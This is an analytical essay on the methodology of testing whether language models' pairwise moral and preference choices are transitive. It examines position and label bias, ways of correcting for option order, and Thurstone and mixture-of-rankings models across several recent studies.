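Reasoning seldom changed the models' verdicts on moral questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models, three times each in thinking and instant modes. The majority verdict differed between modes in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Repeats in the same mode disagreed in up to 7% of scenarios, so part of these differences may be ordinary variation. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The "instant" replies began with a verdict in words, so the study does not compare first tokens with reasoned answers.

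Some evidence suggests that a model's choice depends heavily on its reasoning text. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) altered the internal states of a small Qwen model to shift its behaviour. In several tasks, altering them only during reasoning shifted the model's choices, including those between risky options, about as much as altering them throughout. A first-token probability does not capture the effect of the reasoning text.

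### Models that hide their probabilities

Researchers cannot make the comparison with many current models. Anthropic hides Claude's token probabilities, while Google reveals some of Gemini's. OpenAI's practice varies. Wasson and colleagues could read some from GPT-5.2, but users in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. They report the error for the GPT-5 series and the GPT-5.3 chat model, while GPT-5.1 still returned some probabilities. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has withheld them from its reasoning models since o1-preview. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, says only that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

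Some developers also restrict the temperature. An error message in another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1, and Madur found that Anthropic's interface forbids a temperature of 0 when extended thinking is on. Ajayi and colleagues report running Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning trials at 0, which would have been impossible if the same rule covered that model. For such models, researchers can only count finished answers at the temperature the developer allows, and they cannot calculate the choice probabilities at any other.

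## Option order, wording and the effect of averaging

A program that ignores the question and always picks the first option can appear to have consistent preferences. If a researcher asks it about A and B, B and C, and A and C, listing each pair alphabetically, it picks A over B, B over C and A over C every time, so it appears to follow the ranking A-B-C perfectly. If the researcher reverses every pair, it appears to follow C-B-A just as perfectly. Averaging the two orders gives 50:50 for every pair, so the program looks indifferent and, like the coin in the earlier examples, passes both the weak form and the mixture test.

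A program that picks A every time in one order and never in the other picks A 50% of the time when the two orders are averaged equally. An indifferent chooser would have the same average but would split evenly in each order, so only the separate results for each order distinguish the two.

### How much order matters

Language models are rarely this extreme. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer first in all of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, then second, third and fourth. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

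| Model | Answers at once | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt included five worked examples without reasoning, the smallest model's gap rose to 56.9 points. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias.

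That conclusion may not carry over to preferences. A model that can work out the right answer to an exam question has no reason to fall back on position, but a choice between two similar options has no right answer to work out. In the portfolio study, position mattered most when the options were about equal in value, and asking models to explain themselves first made the bias larger. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that models acting as judges show the most position bias when the candidates are close in quality.

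The direction of the bias varies too. Among the now-old models tested in *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that choices shift towards earlier positions as the list gets longer. This may help explain why two models failed the mixture test when choosing from 18 shuffled watches, since relying more on position would have made their choices look more random.

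### The place or the label

The first option is usually also labelled "A" or "1", so a preference for the first place looks the same as a preference for its label. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over which matters more. It cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that labels had the stronger effect, and a finding that 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order. But if "A" always came first, shuffling the options can't separate the effect of the label from that of the place. *Overwhelmed by Choice* reversed the numbering and still found the drift towards earlier places, so place has some effect of its own.

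When a researcher swaps two options to test a model's preferences, it matters which parts of the prompt change, because the model may favor the first position or the label "A". Suppose the original prompt lists "A: x" above "B: y". Changing it to "A: y" above "B: x" reverses both biases, so comparing the two prompts can remove both. Moving the line "B: y" above "A: x" reverses only the position bias, so x still benefits in both prompts if the model favors the label "A". Chawla and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the options random labels.

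### Correcting for order

Suppose a model's preference for x over y adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing x, and being listed first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. When x comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are 1 + 2 = 3, a probability of 0.95. When x comes second, they are 1 − 2 = −1, a probability of 0.27.

The simplest correction is to average the two probabilities, which gives 0.61. *Hearing the Order* (2025) describes averaging over orders as an established remedy that consistently reduces position bias but requires extra queries. Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds instead. The position terms cancel, leaving log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73, which is the model's choice probability without position bias.

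This works only if the bias is additive, meaning that being listed first adds the same amount to the log-odds of choosing either option. Results from two orders can't test that assumption, because a formula with two unknowns always fits two numbers. If the model instead picks the first option regardless of content 68% of the time, and otherwise picks x with probability p, then p must be 0.85 to produce the same 0.95 and 0.27.

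| Correction | Estimate for x over y |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.61 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.73 |
| Assume the model sometimes ignores the content | 0.85 |

All three estimates are above one half because each exceeds one half exactly when the probabilities of choosing x in the two orders add up to more than 1. The choice of correction therefore cannot change the result for weak stochastic transitivity, but it can for every stricter condition.

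Averaging probabilities over the two option orders can make choices based on a single set of scores look inconsistent if the position bias varies from pair to pair. Suppose x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the bias is 4 for x against z but zero for the other two pairs. The averaged probabilities are 0.73 for x over y, 0.73 for y over z and 0.56 for x over z, which violate moderate stochastic transitivity. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, which match the scores.

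For the smaller Qwen 3 model, Buchanan and Foster estimated an order bias of +0.30 on their specially selected portfolios and about −0.99 on randomly drawn ones, so even the direction of the bias depended on the questions. Averaging log-odds across the two orders of a pair can handle this variation, because it only requires the bias to be the same in both orders of that pair.

The method works poorly with small samples. If the true probability of choosing x is 0.95, ten answers will all be x about 60% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Researchers who can only count answers therefore have to fit a model with a position term to all the pairs together. For someone who wants to know how often users will receive x when the order is random, 0.61 is the correct figure and needs no assumption about the bias.

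### Changing the words

A pair of options can be shown in only two orders, but a question can be worded in countless ways. Buchanan and Foster changed phrases such as "choose the portfolio you prefer" to "select the portfolio you prefer" without changing the numbers. Gemma 2's transitivity score fell from 0.986 to 0.890, while Gemma 4's rose from 0.968 to 0.992. The same change lowered Gemma 2's score for treating identical portfolios alike from 0.80 to 0.17. A researcher therefore can't measure position bias under one wording and subtract it from answers to another.

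The choice of correction also matters more for wording than for order, because with more than two versions of a question, averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities can give opposite preferences. Suppose three wordings give x log-odds of 6, −2 and −2 against y. The average log-odds is 0.67, which gives x a probability of 0.66, so x wins. The corresponding probabilities are 0.998, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so y wins.

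### Why averages can look more consistent

Averaging affects the two main tests differently because the regions they allow have different shapes. The region for mixtures of rankings is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. If all the results being averaged pass this test, their average must pass too. However, an average can also pass when the individual results fail, as when two opposite cycles average to 50:50 for every pair.

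The region for weak stochastic transitivity is not convex, so averaging can also create cycles. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Second table | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The majorities in the first table follow the ranking xyz, and those in the second follow yzx. Their average has a majority cycle but passes the mixture test. The second table fails that test because 0.20 + 0.90 − 0.00 = 1.10, which is above the limit of 1.

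Using a single order instead of averaging can also mislead. Suppose a model has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z, and a position bias of 1.5 towards the first option. The researcher always lists the lower-scoring option first. The log-odds of x over y are then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model usually chooses y. It usually chooses z over y for the same reason. But the log-odds of x over z are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it usually chooses x over z. The result is a majority cycle, although the model has one fixed set of scores. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the cycle.

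Chawla and colleagues asked each question in four wordings and both option orders, and found violations of strong stochastic transitivity when they pooled the answers. Pooling does not explain all of the violations, because they were still significant for every model and task within a fixed wording and order (p < 0.01). But fixing the order does not remove position bias, which can produce violations on its own, as the last example shows.

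### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues examined the effect of averaging directly. They used seven principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity) from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people regard as wrong. Each principle had six one-sentence descriptions of someone violating it, which they sorted into six blocks by how severe human raters had found them. For physical care, the most severe block has a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the mildest has a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

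Each model answered 252 questions about which of two violations was morally worse, covering 21 pairs of principles in six blocks and two orders. Wasson and colleagues read the choice probabilities from the first token and tested each combination of block and order separately, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all. They tested the weak form, the mixture and a stricter version of the weak form, in which the model must follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

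| Model | Weak form | 90% threshold | Mixture | After averaging all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | passes weak form and mixture |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | passes weak form and mixture |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | passes weak form and mixture |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | passes weak form and mixture |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | fails both |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 | |

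Of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets, 36 (60%) passed the weak form, compared with 0.24% of random majority patterns on seven options, although they conclude that most sets had weak or unstable orderings. Most of the 24 failures were narrow, with 15 sets containing just one cycle among their 35 groups of three principles. Reversing a single majority would turn each of these 15 sets into a ranking. No failing set contained more than five cycles, whereas coin tosses would produce almost nine on average.

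One of the cycles is hard to explain by option order. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both judged interrupting a mayor's speech worse than telling a woman she looks like her bulldog, the insult worse than a retired general's vow never to buy American products, and the vow worse than the interruption. Both models gave these answers whichever option came first, so correcting for order would not remove the cycle.

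Averaging all 12 sets produced consistent results for four models, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test in none of its 12 sets but passed it after averaging. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. They also say the average rankings matched none of the separate sets, but their table shows GPT-5.2 following its average ranking exactly in both orders of the fourth block.

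"Artifact" seems a fair description of the mixture test results, because averaging conflicting tables moves the results towards 50:50, where the test is easy to pass. It is a less fair description of the results for the weak form. If the 12 sets had nothing in common, their averages would lean in random directions and almost never form a ranking. Four passes out of five suggest a real tendency across the sets, though not a ranking that the models followed in each one.

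Averaging also affects the comparison with people. All 28 participants in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, whose design Wasson and colleagues followed, satisfied both the weak form and the mixture model. But Wasson and colleagues cite that study as an example of research that combines responses across items, so its results are more comparable to the models' averaged results than to those from the 60 separate sets. Its analysis also had to allow for sampling error, which the exact token probabilities do not have.

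### When decisive choices fail the mixture test

A model can rank options clearly and still fail the mixture test, so passing it only 13 times out of 60 is not necessarily much worse than passing the weak form 36 times. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 90% of the time. It clearly ranks x above y above z, but a mixture of rankings would have to put x above z at least 98% of the time. The model therefore fails the mixture test, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 is 1.08, which is above the limit of 1.

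In the study, at least three of the eight sets that met the 90% threshold failed the mixture test, one from Llama 4 Maverick and two from GPT-5.2. In such a set, the model follows its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, so no triangle inequality can be broken by more than 0.10. These models failed because they were slightly less decisive on some pairs than on others.

With exact probabilities, even a trivial discrepancy counts as a failure unless the researcher allows some tolerance. Probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.997 break the triangle inequality by 0.001, and changing each by about 0.0003 would remove the violation. They would pass with a tolerance of 0.001 but fail with a tolerance of one in a million. Wasson and colleagues say they used a tolerance, but their methods section has an unfilled placeholder where the number should be, and they do not report how large the violations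 were. The 47 failures could therefore include both small and large violations. The researchers have made the 60 tables of choice probabilities public, so others can measure how large each violation is.

### Rankings that turn upside down

Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block. In this count, a swap of two neighbouring principles counts the same as a complete reversal of the list. Comparing the published rankings pair by pair, for blocks where a model had a ranking in both orders, shows more clearly how much the rankings changed.

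| Model | Blocks compared | Pairs that changed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 to 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18 to 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

When the order was reversed, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed their rankings, while the other three models almost completely flipped theirs. In the most severe block, Grok had originally ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst case and a US ambassador's joke about stupid Americans as the mildest. After the reversal, it judged the joke worse than the man's behaviour at least 90% of the time.

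Wasson and colleagues treat these reversals as order effects and note that people show similar ones. A simple preference for the first or second position does not explain the reversals well. If position alone decided the answers, the ranking in the original order would match the sequence in which the researchers listed the principles. But Grok's original-order rankings in the first and fourth blocks differ from each other, and each differs from GPT-5.2's ranking for the same block in only one pair, so Grok seems to have responded to the content.

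An error in processing the data would produce the same pattern. When the situations swap places, the answer "1" refers to a different situation, so the researcher must swap the labels back before calculating a ranking. If that step were missed for three of the models, their rankings would appear to reverse even if they gave the same moral judgments in both orders. This explanation is only an inference from the published rankings, but the raw token probabilities are also public and should show whether it is correct.

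Such an error would not affect the 36, 8 and 13 passes, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking. But the three models account for 18 of the 26 order effects, so the order-effect result would be largely wrong. The error could also affect the averages, because combining a set of choices with its near opposite pushes the probabilities towards 50:50. That would help to explain how Gemini failed the mixture test 12 times and then passed it. The cancellation can't have been complete, since the averages for Gemini and Grok still put physical care first and loyalty last. The averages involve the same cancellation if the reversals are real rather than an error.

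### When a changed answer is an error

It is hard to defend giving different answers to two prompts that present the same options and the same information. Wasson and colleagues say that a decision-maker should not reach a different moral conclusion because of which situation came first. The survey on reward modelling gives a similar example, in which adding words such as "more" or "less" to logically equivalent questions steers models' answers towards those words.

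It is sometimes reasonable to let the order of options affect a choice. Someone who is truly indifferent loses nothing by taking the first option, and order can carry information, as in a list of search results with the most relevant first. Neither exception applies when a model switches between two clearly different options because their order changed, and the prompt gives no reason to think that the order means anything.

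Changing the descriptions differs from changing the option order because it changes the cases being judged. GPT-5.2 ranked the sanctity violation worst of the seven in the third block, in both orders, but sixth or seventh worst in the sixth block. The violation in the third block is a woman having sexual relations with a dead loved one, and the one in the sixth is a man in a bar offering sex to anyone who buys him a drink. A chooser who judged the cases on their merits could well rank them differently. The change looks inconsistent only if "sanctity" is a single option with one fixed place in the ranking.

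Averaging over the six blocks makes that assumption, and it also makes the resulting ranking hard to interpret because the blocks did not fully equalise severity. Human raters judged the violation of physical care to be worse than the violation of loyalty in every block, by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale. The models may have put physical care first and loyalty last because they value the principles in that order, or because the cruelty in these examples was worse than the disloyalty.

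## Does a language model hold one ranking or several?

Researchers who fit statistical models to language models' choices disagree about whether those choices reflect one ranking or several. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent values, and that a single list of scores describes those values well. Chawla and colleagues argue that a model's choices often reflect several rankings, and that averaging hides these rankings.

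### One set of scores for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply "A" or "B". In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, then ten more times with the outcomes swapped, and combined the answers.

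Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection and fitted scores to the answers. Then they repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the scores each time. They fitted the scores with Thurstone's model, giving each outcome its own mean and variance so that some outcomes could be noisier than others.

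To test the scores, they predicted choices between pairs left out of the fitting. A prediction counted as correct if it favoured the outcome the model chose more than half the time. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had higher accuracy and fewer majority cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A later study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four topics: religion, animals, countries and policy. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%.

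When two outcomes were close in value, some models chose the same letter regardless of which outcome was listed first. GPT-4o always answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, but it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, because averaging the answers from the two orders made held-out choices easier to predict. But averaging would also help if GPT-4o slightly preferred the car and had a stronger bias towards the letter A, in which case the resulting 50:50 split would hide a weak preference.

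### What a good fit leaves out

This measure of accuracy ignores how often the model chooses the favoured outcome. Suppose a chooser follows the ranking wxyz in 60% of answers and the reverse in the other 40%. In every pair, it then picks the option ranked higher in wxyz 60% of the time. Any scores in that order predict the more frequent choice in every pair, so accuracy is 100% and there are no cycles, even though the chooser has two opposite rankings.

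Predicting the percentages wouldn't reveal the second ranking either. A Thurstone model can match them to within about a tenth of a percentage point if each option's standard deviation is 100 times that of the next option down. A good fit therefore shows that one set of scores can describe the choices between pairs, but not that the chooser has only one ranking.

A wide range of outcomes also makes prediction easier. Suppose 500 outcomes fall into ten equal categories, and a model ranks the categories perfectly but has arbitrary preferences within each one. Only about 10% of pairs come from the same category, so scores that do no better than chance on those pairs still predict about 95% of choices. Cycles can occur only among three outcomes from the same category, so at most about 0.2% of sets of three can be cycles.

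Models do seem less stable within categories. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Thurstone scores for five models choosing between 50 outcomes in different contexts: answering a plain question, or writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the categories held, but the order within them varied substantially. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region score the same as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Ajayi and colleagues, whose tests compared versions of the same outcome, recommend scepticism about "emergent values" until models almost always favour the better version.

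However, the 94.4% accuracy in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* comes from fits within single topics, so easy comparisons across topics cannot explain it. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) gives more evidence of consistency on a narrow subject. Autenrieth took 48 teaching principles from a panel of education experts and wrote three German scenarios for each: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that violated it. He then asked GPT-5.1 about each of the 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times, five in each order.

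Only 22 of 10,000 randomly drawn sets of three scenarios (0.22%) formed a cycle, and Thurstone scores matched 92.8% of the choices. If GPT-5.1 had ranked only the three kinds of scenario and chosen arbitrarily within each kind, about 2.7% of the sets would have formed cycles, and scores would have matched roughly 84% to 87% of the choices. GPT-5.1 therefore also distinguished consistently between scenarios of the same kind. Autenrieth measured accuracy on the same pairs used to fit the scores, but overfitting was probably slight because the fit had only 144 means and 144 variances for more than 10,000 pairs.

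Option order still seems to have mattered on close pairs. GPT-5.1 split its ten answers evenly on 1,018 pairs, and by 6 to 4 or 7 to 3 on about 1,200. If it had tossed a coin on the close pairs, about 2,700 would have split 6 to 4 or 7 to 3. Many of the even splits therefore probably came from pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the same letter in both orders.

### The case for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which joke was funnier, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life (the time it takes half of a radioactive sample to decay). Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, and the models answered each version more than once.

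To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, they first ordered the items by Borda count, an item's average share of wins against all the others. For any three items i, j and k in that order, the deficit is

max( max[P(i over j), P(j over k)] − P(i over k), 0 )

With probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the deficit is 0.20. They averaged this over all 19,600 sets of three.

Sampling error alone produces some deficit, so they compared the observed deficit with that of a null model in which P(i over j) depends only on the difference between the two Borda counts. In the null model, a larger difference never lowers the probability, but the curve is otherwise fitted to the data. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this model and found that the real deficit was significantly larger in nearly every combination of language model and task.

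The null model is only an approximation, even for a chooser with fixed scores and equal noise. If a language model almost always picks the larger city, the cities' Borda counts depend almost entirely on rank. The gap in Borda counts between the largest and second largest cities is then about the same as the gap between the 20th and 21st, although the first comparison may be much easier. The approximation works best when scores are close together, so the estimated excess could be wrong in tasks where they are far apart.

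As an alternative to one ranking, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each component k has a weight πₖ, its own scores θₖ, and a probability αₖ of answering at random:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))) ]

Suppose two components have weights of 70% and 30%, each answers at random 10% of the time, and the score gap is 2 in the first and −2 in the second. The first component chooses i 84% of the time and the second 16%, so the model as a whole chooses i 64% of the time.

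They allowed up to five components and summarised the weights as an "effective" number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. In human answers to the car dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.57. Choices that follow the largest component tend to spare children and pregnant women, and choices that follow the second tend to spare people with high-status jobs.

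The table gives the effective number for each model. The figures in brackets are the typical excess deficit within a fixed wording and order, in percentage points.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64* (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
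| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49* (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81* (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97* (not listed) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. Two of the numbers are close to the maximum of five, so they may reflect that limit more than the data. When Chawla and colleagues simulated choosers with one, two, three or five components, their method also recovered the scores less accurately for those with five.

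A model can have several components without having several sets of values. Several components also appear in questions about cities and isotopes, which have correct answers. Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra components in these tasks to persistent confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main component. Qwen 2.5 is similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

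To check for overfitting, they divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without random answers. It helped most with half-lives and car dilemmas and little or not at all with jokes and cities. They say this is because the choices about jokes and cities mostly had one component. But the effective number of components averages 2.3 for cities and 2.4 for half-lives, so it does not explain why the mixture helped more with half-lives than with cities.

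### Where the mixture has only one component

In eight of the 28 combinations, the effective number is 1.00, but the choices still violate the strong form by more than the null model predicts. The fitted mixtures cannot explain these violations, because a single Bradley–Terry component always satisfies the strong form, and adding random answers only moves its probabilities closer to one half without changing their order. OLMo's choices about half-lives have one of the largest excesses in the table, and the mixture fitted to them has only one component.

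These violations could come from the letters used to label the items. Chawla and colleagues assigned the letters at random, but their published algorithm draws two letters for each pair and keeps them attached to the same items in every wording and order. If the program worked this way, an item whose letter the model tends to choose had an advantage in every answer for that pair.

Suppose x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the model favours one letter, which adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the option labelled with it. By chance, x gets that letter against y, y gets it against z, and z gets it against x. The model then chooses x over y and y over z 88% of the time, but x over z only 73% of the time. This violates the strong and moderate forms, and even the triangle inequality, because 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.73 = 1.03, which is more than 1. The violation would remain when wording and order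 are fixed, as it does in the results. Chawla and colleagues mention that they could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they checked only wording and order.

Label bias cannot easily explain why the mixture predicts held-out pairs better, because those pairs have their own randomly assigned letters. The better predictions are therefore stronger evidence for the mixture than the violations are.

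### Which single-ranking model did the test reject?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. But their null model assumes the noise has the same distribution for every item. As shown earlier, options with unequal noise can violate the strong form even when their scores are fixed. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so the test does not reject their model. Neither does the held-out comparison, because both of its single-ranking models assume equal noise.

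The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem, because Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth counted majority cycles, while Chawla and colleagues measured violations of the strong form. The earlier example with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 violates the strong form by 0.09 but contains no cycle. GPT-OSS's cycle of athlete, executive and old woman would be stronger evidence against a single ranking, because unequal variances cannot produce it, but it is one example from 19,600 sets of three. The study's appendix states that it also reports violations of the weak form, but the table omits them. The table's "MST" column measures departures from the rule that odds multiply, not violations of the moderate form.

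A large variance for a single item can also look like several rankings. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 ordered all the other cities with certainty and only Denver's position varied. We could then make a Thurstone model match the choice probabilities as closely as we like by giving Denver a large variance and the other cities almost none, and spacing their scores to fit how often Denver is chosen over each of them. We could not tell from pairwise choices whether DeepSeek-R1 had several rankings or one ranking and a very uncertain estimate of Denver's size.

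The two explanations make different predictions when several items move up or down the ranking together. Suppose w and x are adults, y and z are children, and a language model follows the ranking wxyz 60% of the time and yzwx 40% of the time. It always chooses w over x and y over z, and it chooses either adult over either child 60% of the time. These choices satisfy the moderate form, but a Thurstone model with independent noise cannot closely reproduce them, whatever its variances.

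To see why, suppose that P(w over x) and P(y over z) are at least q, where q is one half or more, and that P(x over y) is at least one half. Let t be the number for which Φ(t) = q, and write σ for an option's standard deviation. By Thurstone's formula,

u(w) − u(x) ≥ t√(σ(w)² + σ(x)²) ≥ tσ(w)

u(y) − u(z) ≥ t√(σ(y)² + σ(z)²) ≥ tσ(z)

Since u(x) is at least u(y), adding these gives

u(w) − u(z) ≥ t(σ(w) + σ(z)) ≥ t√(σ(w)² + σ(z)²)

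so P(w over z) must also be at least q. If the model chooses w over x and y over z 99% of the time, it must choose w over z at least 99% of the time, far more than the 60% in the example.

If the adults shared some of their noise, a single set of scores could produce these choices too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this shared noise from several rankings. The two accounts then differ mostly in how they describe the choices, because any score-plus-noise model without ties is itself a mixture of rankings. Pairwise data can, however, show whether items vary independently or move together in groups.

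### Do the components follow the wording?

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to the total number of wins for each pair across all four wordings and both orders. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, which for jokes was a comedian with professional experience. If the role changed the model's ranking of the jokes, the fitted mixture could contain one component for prompts with the role and another for prompts without it.

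The tests within fixed wordings do not rule this out, because they do not show that the same components appear in each wording. To check this, researchers would have to fit the mixture separately to each version or let the weights depend on wording and order. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the writing task affected their models' choices much more than paraphrasing did, which is a reason to expect differences.

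A model that answers immediately, such as Qwen 2.5, is unlikely to draw a new ranking for each answer, because the prompt fixes its logits. Any extra components fitted to its answers must either reflect differences between prompts or be a convenient way to describe one table of probabilities. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 could settle on a standard while it reasons and then apply it, so it could more plausibly use different rankings on different occasions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their components lack independent validation.

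### Why did most of the moral-choice tables fit no mixture?

Answering at random is equivalent to following a ranking drawn at random, so every mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit is also a mixture of rankings in the general sense. Its probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality and all the other conditions for such mixtures. But no mixture of rankings fits 47 of the 60 separate tables in the study by Wasson and colleagues.

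The two studies used different models and questions. Wasson and colleagues also turned reasoning off, while several of the smaller models in the other study reasoned before choosing. A model might settle on one standard when it reasons about a car accident, but judge each pair of moral violations separately when it answers without reasoning.

Pooling is a more specific explanation. Wasson and colleagues tested each order and set of descriptions separately, while Chawla and colleagues combined eight versions of every question before fitting the mixture. As shown earlier, averaging Wasson and colleagues' tables made four of their five models pass the mixture test. But those averages also combined different descriptions of each principle, so this is not a direct test of how much pooling orders and wordings matters.

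The studies also set different standards of success. Wasson and colleagues passed a table only if some mixture reproduced its exact probabilities, while Chawla and colleagues required only that a mixture predict better than a single Bradley–Terry model. In the label example, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73, no mixture fits exactly, so the choices fail the first test. They can still pass the second, because the nearest mixture misses each probability by about one percentage point, while the best Bradley–Terry scores miss the last one by about 22 points.

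The disagreement would be easier to judge if Wasson and colleagues had reported the size of the violations they found, and if Chawla and colleagues had reported whether their choice frequencies satisfied the triangle inequality.

### A comparison that could decide

A fair comparison would add a Thurstone model with unequal variances to the held-out test and judge all the models by how well they predict the percentages. With 50 items, this model has 98 free parameters, compared with 49 for Bradley–Terry and up to 254 for the mixture. The researchers would draw new letters for every question and fit the models separately for each wording and order. If the Thurstone model predicted new pairs as well as the mixture did, there would be little reason to assume that the language model holds several rankings.

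They could also test the conditions that each explanation implies. The table assumes enough data, or exact probabilities, to rule out sampling error.

| Result within one wording and order | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The moderate form and the four-option rule hold | One set of scores with independent noise may be enough |
| Either fails, but a mixture of rankings fits | Items move together, as they would with several rankings or shared noise |
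| No mixture fits, but the weak form holds | One majority ranking, with errors that depend on the pair |
| No mixture fits and the weak form fails | Neither explanation works for that prompt |

With 50 items, a computer cannot check every condition for a mixture of rankings, but it can easily check the triangle inequality for all 19,600 sets of three and run the full test on small groups of items. Position bias can cause violations in data from a single presentation order, so researchers would need to check whether a result holds in both orders and after averaging the log-odds across them.

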